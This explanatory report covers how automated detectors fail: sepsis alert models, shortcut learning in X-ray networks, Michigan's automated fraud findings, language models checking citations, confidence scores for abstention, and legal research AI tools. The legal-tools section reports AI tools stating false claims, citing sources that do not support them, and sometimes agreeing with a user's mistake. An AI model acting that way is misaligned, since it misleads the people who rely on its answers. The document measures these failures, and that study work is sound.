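A detector learns from past cases, so it can fail when new cases differ from them or when nobody finds out which of its alerts were right. It can also do harm when people act on an alert without checking it. This happened in Michigan, where errors in a state agency's computer system led to false fraud accusations against about 40,000 people.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

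Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to warn staff about patients at risk. Epic Systems supplies medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

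Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 67 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert could have sped up treatment in few cases.

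Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by ordering them. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition, but a warning is much more useful before the doctor notices the problem than after.

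Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have made the model miss more sepsis cases and wouldn't have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to a later comparison summarized in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Conditions can also change within one hospital, which engineers call drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that total sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent when Covid-19 reached those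 hospitals. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker on average. The University of Michigan paused its use of the model.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The second version beat the original at every site. The table shows its results when each site's threshold was low enough to catch 60 percent of cases.

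| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 25 would therefore set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. The recall of 60 percent excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was ready, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, recall there falls to about 42 percent.

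The result also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or hourly predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version, without retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted each stay once, 14.5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, 4 percent of alerts were right. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, silencing alerts for eight hours lowered the hourly AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

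The second version is clearly better, and 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used it in August 2025, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

A model can also seem accurate because it has learned something other than the disease, which researchers call shortcut learning. In a well-known 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH X-rays.

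The researchers found that a network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. It could use differences between hospitals such as their machines and the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Because pneumonia was more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network could improve its predictions by treating any sign of that hospital as evidence of pneumonia. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.86.

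The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only about 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. Testing on the original hospitals couldn't reveal the problem because the shortcut also worked on their new X-rays.

### Criminals who adapt and outcomes that nobody sees

Pattern detection can fail to catch fraud because criminals change their methods when banks block them, whereas tumors don't change their appearance to get past a radiologist. Someone with a hundred stolen card numbers can learn from each declined attempt, varying the amount, the shop and the time of day until a payment goes through.

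After British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, some fraud moved to payments by internet, phone and post. Losses on those payments more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, while losses on lost and stolen cards roughly halved. Part of the rise came from the rapid growth of online shopping. Pattern detectors face the same problem as PINs, because a model trained on last year's fraud has no examples of a method that criminals invented to avoid it.

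When a bank blocks a payment, it also loses evidence it needs to check its detector, because nobody can dispute a payment that never went through. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, the next model is trained to repeat the old one's mistakes. The next model has no recent examples of the most suspicious-looking payments if the bank leaves the blocked ones out.

One solution is to let a few of these payments through at random. Suppose a bank would normally block 10,000 payments a month but allows 100 of them, and cardholders dispute 60. The bank can estimate that about 6,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and that it has been turning away about 4,000 honest payments. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the bank has to cover the 60 frauds.

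In medicine, a model's alerts can influence the data used to judge whether they were correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Sepsis rates didn't change when the second version of the model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but the first version had already been sending alerts at all four sites.

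### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud by people claiming benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared claims with the wages employers reported and sent the claimant a questionnaire if it found a discrepancy. Anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, automatically received a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The system then issued notices, demanded repayment with a penalty and, if necessary, arranged to seize tax refunds.

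One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, missed an online questionnaire about a job she had left. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and added a penalty of $28,380.

Michigan's unemployment fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015 affected 49,910 people, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state reviewed 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that staff had also handled. The more widely quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The final rates imply about 44,000 false findings. Some people had more than one, so this roughly fits the agency's figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused,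 reported in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

A basic fault of the software was that it couldn't judge intent. The state concluded that in most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to commit fraud. The software often correctly flagged a problem with the payments but wrongly classified it as fraud.

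The agency made that step a rule by writing "logic trees" that treated a failure to respond as guilt, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, put them into code. The agency also averaged people's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the person seems to have worked while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of an early group of reversals to averaging, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

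A consulting company, CSG, had recommended the averaging for cases in which neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good information. It had also recommended that an examiner review the computer's decisions, but the agency let the computer decide many cases alone. The agency didn't warn people in its new questionnaire that failing to reply would count as fraud. State law set the penalties of up to 400 percent, the Associated Press noted.

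Adding a human to the process wouldn't have been enough. Staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the computer, and the state reversed 44 percent of the cases they handled. The difference between 44 and 85 percent doesn't reliably show how much staff helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that victims could receive damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million, Michigan Public (2022) reported. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the money, by Bridge Michigan's count, because the settlement covered only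 people whose money the state had taken without giving them a proper chance to respond.

In a separate federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims. The court held that no clearly established law forbade the questionnaires and notices in the four remaining plaintiffs' circumstances, because these plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before losing any money (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*). It didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. The agency replaced its computer system on November 9, 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*).

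### Language models that look for false citations

Some academic conferences now use software to find AI-invented references. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, checked its 2026 submissions this way and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well twelve language models could detect false references without looking anything up. Of the 2,526 references, 1,036 were genuine, mostly to papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2023. A few of the false ones came from published papers, but the researchers made most of them, for instance by swapping two papers' author lists, changing a word or two in a title or inventing an entire paper. The test covers only details such as authors, title and venue, not whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for.

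A second set contained 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, many too recent to be in the models' training data. The table shows how often seven of the models wrongly flagged genuine papers, along with their recall on the first set.

| Model | False references caught | Genuine 2021–23 papers flagged | Genuine 2024–25 papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 76% |
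| Llama 4 Maverick | 61% | 15% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7% | 7% |

Eight of the twelve models flagged more than half of the recent papers, apparently because they treated any paper they didn't recognize as fake. In an article with 40 genuine references from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 would flag about 30 and Opus 4.7 about three.

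Only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did as well on recent papers as on older ones. They have the latest training data of the twelve models, but that can't fully explain the result, since GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025 and it still flagged 41 percent. The Claude models may have learned not to treat the unfamiliar as false, or they may have seen these papers in training. A further test pointed toward the first explanation for Opus but couldn't rule out the second.

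The models can also change without notice. The Claude figures in the table date from May 2026. When the researchers repeated the first test in September, with the same model names, prompts and settings, Opus caught 91 percent of the false references but wrongly flagged 15 percent of the genuine ones, twice as many as before. A conference that had chosen its threshold for human review in May would have had to test the model again.

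Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised its recall to 97 percent, but it still flagged 48 percent of the older genuine papers. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database has gaps. It worked better to have an ordinary program check references first and send only the unclear ones to a language model. With Sonnet 4.6 as that model, this method caught 99 percent of false references and flagged 4 percent of genuine ones. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

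As with fraud alerts, most flags would be wrong because false references are rare. If 2 percent of references are false, only about 16 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right, the best figure among the language models working alone. Each flag is also an accusation against a named author, so Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend treating a flag only as a reason for a person to check the reference.

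### What a score shows about one case

A detector's score is useful for deciding which cases to check first, but it isn't necessarily a probability. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 25 doesn't mean a 25 percent chance of sepsis. To estimate that chance, a hospital has to check how many of its own recent patients with similar scores developed sepsis.

Even a well-calibrated probability describes a group. At the University of Michigan, about 13 of every 100 patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, but the alert didn't show which 13. Identifying them requires new evidence. If a further test were positive for 90 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it, about 12 of the 100 flagged patients would test positive and have sepsis, and about 9 would test positive without having it. A positive result would therefore raise a flagged patient's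 chance of sepsis from 13 to about 57 percent.

A second check helps only if it adds information the detector didn't have. A doctor can examine the patient, and a bank can ask the cardholder about a payment. An official who applies the same rules to the same data as the detector will usually reach the same conclusion, even if it is wrong.

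## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Researchers can predict to some extent when a model is likely to be wrong by calculating a confidence score for each answer. The score is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a system can use it to respond "I don't know" when the score is low. These scores work best on short factual questions like the ones researchers used to develop them, and they often miss errors that a model repeats every time it is asked the same question.

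A useful score ranks right answers above wrong ones. As with the sepsis models, AUC measures how well it does this, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A score presented as a probability should also be calibrated.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

The method that needs the least extra computation uses the token probabilities that the model already calculates. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90, 80 and 50 percent. Multiplying them gives 36 percent for the whole answer. Longer answers get lower products because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or 71 percent. Both numbers describe one particular wording. A model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each looks uncertain even though they all mean the same thing.

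Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This can be done with any chatbot, but the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number is often too high. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a variant called P(True). They showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "True" as the score.

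A third approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version of this consistency check, with two answers per question. Semantic entropy, explained below, is a more precise version.

The last method uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token in each layer. Researchers collect a model's answers to thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activations from one layer, often at the last token. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. A trained probe adds almost no computation, but building one requires marked answers and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

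### Semantic entropy in ten answers

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when repeatedly asked the same question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, the model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

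Their method has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Have a language model compare the answers, and put two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Estimate the probability p of each meaning as its group's share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

Suppose seven answers name KRAS G12C, two name KRAS G12D and one names a different protein, EGFR. The probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. If the software grouped answers by wording instead of meaning, ten differently worded answers would score 2.30 even if they all meant the same thing.

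Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread, which isn't quite the same as how likely the most common one is to be right. Ten answers split evenly between two groups have an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 in the example, although neither group has as much support as the most common answer there.

Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service was launched. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The software put these in separate groups and so treated the model as uncertain, even though the answers didn't conflict.

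The researchers compared four methods of detecting wrong answers on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both a simple probe and entropy based on wording. An AUC of 0.79 means that, given one right answer and one wrong answer, the method rates the wrong one as more reliable about a fifth of the time.

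### How much models know about what they know

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. The model could compare the given options but had trouble recognizing when all of them were wrong.

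They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The table shows the AUC of these predictions for the largest model. Neither version was trained on math word problems.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
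|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing code | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictions carried over only partly to new tasks, where they were often poorly calibrated. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave nearly everything a low probability of success.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the predictions relied partly on information specific to the model, and not only on which questions are hard for everyone.

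Later results suggest that a model's internal activations often add little to predictions of whether its answer is right. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved these predictions by about 3 percentage points or less compared with features of the prompt, such as the category of question. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a detector that already used information from the model's output. AUC rose by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another on multiple-choice questions, and by less than 0.01 on a test about whether identifiers existed. A score that mostly reflects how hard a question is can still help decide when a model should abstain, but it won't identify easy questions that a particular model gets wrong.

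### Fewer answers, fewer mistakes

A system with a confidence score needs a threshold below which it declines to answer. Raising the threshold usually lowers the share of answers that are wrong, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared several ways of deciding when to abstain, using Qwen3-14B, an open model. One was a "selector", a copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions to judge whether a proposed answer was right. They calibrated its scores on 500 further questions. The system showed an answer only if the selector's calibrated score exceeded a threshold.

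The researchers tested it on new TriviaQA questions and, without recalibrating it, on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The table shows results on 200 questions from each set, averaged over three training runs. "Wrong" is the share of given answers that were incorrect.

| Threshold | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
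| 60% | 45.7% | 16.1% | 17.0% | 39.2% |
| 75% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 34.9% |
| 85% | 18.8% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 36.0% |
| 90% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 38.5% |
| 95% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 66.7% |

On TriviaQA, raising the threshold from 60 to 85 percent removed about 6 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 21 right ones. The higher threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least three and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

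On NQ-Open, the system answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its answers didn't become reliably more accurate. At a threshold of 85 percent, at least 85 percent of the answers should have been right, but only 64 percent were. The selector still ranked answers fairly well on the larger NQ-Open test, with an AUC of 0.79, so much of the problem was that its probabilities were too high for the new questions. (The last row is based on only three answers, two of them wrong.)

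The selector still did better than the alternatives on TriviaQA. Averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, it answered 30.9 percent of the 2,000 questions and got 14.5 percent of those wrong. Using calibrated P(True) scores from the original model produced answers to 20.2 percent of the questions, and 23.0 percent of those answers were wrong. When the researchers just told the model the threshold in the prompt, it answered 79.4 percent of the questions and got 42.9 percent of those wrong.

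They also tried using reinforcement learning to teach the model itself to abstain. With a threshold of t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned nothing. The best of four versions answered 27.6 percent of the TriviaQA questions and got 22.1 percent of those wrong, but results varied widely between runs.

This kind of training compares each response with the average of other responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, the threshold lowers all the rewards equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The model then gets no signal about the penalty for guessing until it happens to abstain. Reinforcement learning may still be able to teach abstention, especially since the selector also trained on more questions.

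These error rates are probably somewhat too high, because a program graded the answers by matching text. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting for these grading errors hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

Most people who use a commercial model can't train it, but they can change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that asks for a confidence score and states payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also gives five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

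The table compares I-CALM with three other methods on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts: asking normally, allowing "I don't know" without further guidance, and showing only the answers with the highest stated confidence. The cutoff for the last method was set to give the same coverage as I-CALM.

| Method | GPT-5 mini: answered | GPT-5 mini: wrong | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: answered | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: wrong | Llama 3 8B: answered | Llama 3 8B: wrong |
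|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal question | 97% | 53.3% | 99.9% | 44.4% | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| "I don't know" allowed | 29.0% | 22.0% | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 70.6% | 33.0% | 44.7% | 57.1% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Letting models answer "I don't know" had unpredictable effects and made Llama abstain on nearly every question. I-CALM was clearly the best method for Llama when the methods were compared at the same share of questions answered. It made little difference for Gemini and did slightly worse than stated confidence alone for GPT-5 mini.

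Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see what it would have answered. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64 percent of the answers that would have been wrong but only 19 percent of those that would have been right, so its abstentions were far from random.

The models still answered more often than the payoffs justified. Answering beats abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70 percent. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5 percent of the time, Gemini's 67.8 percent and Llama's 48.5 percent, so all three would have earned more by abstaining on every question.

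When Zong and colleagues raised GPT-5 mini's penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, its share of wrong answers stayed at about 42 percent. When they instead offered 40 points for abstaining, the share fell to 28.5 percent. With that reward, the best strategy is never to answer, yet the model still gave 68 percent of the right answers it had. The payoffs seem to work as a general hint to be careful rather than as numbers the model calculates with.

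### When a model is consistently wrong

Methods that compare several answers can detect an error only if the model's answers vary. If a model has learned a popular myth, it may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy of those answers will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address such errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's first answer. They tested error detectors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions.

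| Method | AUC on varying errors | AUC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same data set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two models, same data set | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors because of how the researchers defined them. The drop for probes is more informative because it suggests that these errors also look more like right answers inside the model. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, a larger share of their errors may therefore be ones that checking for agreement between answers can't detect.

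The last row of the table shows a partial solution. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the probe on the first model. This can't help when both models have learned the same myth, so a system needs an outside source to catch those errors.

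Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. They looked for errors that no rephrasing or change of instructions or sampling settings could correct. Such errors made up 36 percent of wrong responses when the models had to answer, but only 4 percent when one of the instructions invited them to say "I don't know". Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of these remaining errors, and methods that used the models' internal activations did best.

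*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) shows in a small test that agreement can also mislead when a model has documents to work from. A program blocked answers that varied too much or overlapped too little with the supplied text. When two sources conflicted, GPT-4o usually picked one and repeated it consistently, and 70 percent of its answers got through. Telling GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of these errors, but it also made the model refuse one of ten questions it could have answered. With only ten questions of each kind, the percentages are rough.

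### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

A probe may learn to recognize something other than errors, just as the pneumonia detectors learned to recognize hospitals. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model outputs from question answering, summarizing, and turning structured data into text. For one Llama model, 86 percent of the outputs based on structured data contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the outputs from the other two tasks.

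A rule that flagged every output based on structured data, and no others, had an AUC of 0.71. Published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on the same outputs. The AUC of a simple probe trained on RAGTruth fell to 0.51 when it was tested on another data set.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) were less pessimistic in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*. They found that activations do contain information about whether an answer is true, but that error detectors carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. Training detectors on more varied data can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites research in which probes trained on one data set lost about 25 percent of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 data sets carried over well. The paper proposes that models represent truth in several ways, some general and some specific to a subject.

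In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove misleading cues. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, for example, an ordinary probe can learn to detect length. The researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. They balanced the examples so that neither the answer nor the added word helped on its own. To do better than chance, the probe had to combine the word with information about whether the answer was right.

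They trained these probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of questions. AUC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other, higher than for ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. However, 0.57 is barely better than chance (0.5), and the models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. The two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens, so the balanced examples may not explain the whole difference.

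Limited access to commercial models may be an easier problem to solve. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate open model to read the finished text, and a probe on that model's activations flags unsupported content. This method doesn't need the internals of the model that wrote the text. The paper tests it only in English and makes no claims about medicine, law or finance.

### Long answers

A single confidence score is of little use for a long answer that mixes well-known facts with guesses. Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer and assigns a probability of 99 percent to each of 198 tokens and 10 percent to each of the two that make up a date. The geometric mean of these probabilities is still about 97 percent, so using it as the confidence score would not show that the date is doubtful.

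Sampling the whole answer again doesn't solve this, because one version may describe a person's family and the next their career, which looks like disagreement although the facts don't conflict. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. The original model gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers and the original claim. Each claim's score was the average entropy across its questions.

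The researchers tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. It detected false claims better than asking the model directly or using a version of P(True). However, P(True) was slightly better at choosing which claims to keep once the system had discarded more than a fifth of them.

The method needs many extra responses. With 30 claims and two questions for each, the model has to write 180 more answers, which the software has to compare. The method can still miss a false claim that the model repeats every time.

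## How much do search, tools and formal checking help?

Search gives a model facts it didn't learn in training, and running code lets it calculate without arithmetic mistakes. Both make answers more accurate, but they leave errors that are harder to notice than an invented fact, such as a real source cited for something it doesn't say. A formal proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee, though only for claims that someone can state in a precise mathematical language.

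### Five steps to a cited answer

An AI legal research tool turns a lawyer's question into a search query, finds documents, and picks passages from them. A language model then writes claims based on the passages, and the tool attaches citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research. Their examples show how an error can enter at each step.

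An AI tool may search for the wrong issue. When asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law.

Retrieved documents may resemble the question without answering it. Researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther. Documents can also be relevant but discredited. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, running on the older GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted medical papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases but advised caution in only three.

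The passage a search tool gives the model may leave out the most important information. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, citing a case in which the state's Supreme Court discussed the law and then struck it down. The tools don't show exactly which text they pass to the model, so it's unclear whether the passage lacked the ruling or the model ignored it.

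The model may also misread a passage that contains the answer. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product, reported that a court had recognized players' rights to what they created in the game Second Life. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's developer.

Finally, the citation may be wrong or missing. Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out overruled cases. If so, users cannot see the source of the claims that most need checking.

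### Legal research tools in 2024 and since

Magesh and colleagues asked each tool 202 questions in the spring of 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no sources for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
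|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions when it had no documents to work from. All three tools hallucinated less often, but still far more than their makers had promised. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

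Part of the improvement came from answering less often. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21 percent of its responses and the two Thomson Reuters tools in about 45 percent. Magesh and colleagues found that when those two tools responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The researchers also compared each wrong answer with the documents the tool had found, to work out what had probably caused the error. The table shows how often each cause contributed, and some errors had more than one.

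| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source from the wrong court, place or time | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw usually found useful documents and then misread them, so a more capable language model would probably have helped it most. Lexis+ AI had more trouble finding the right documents.

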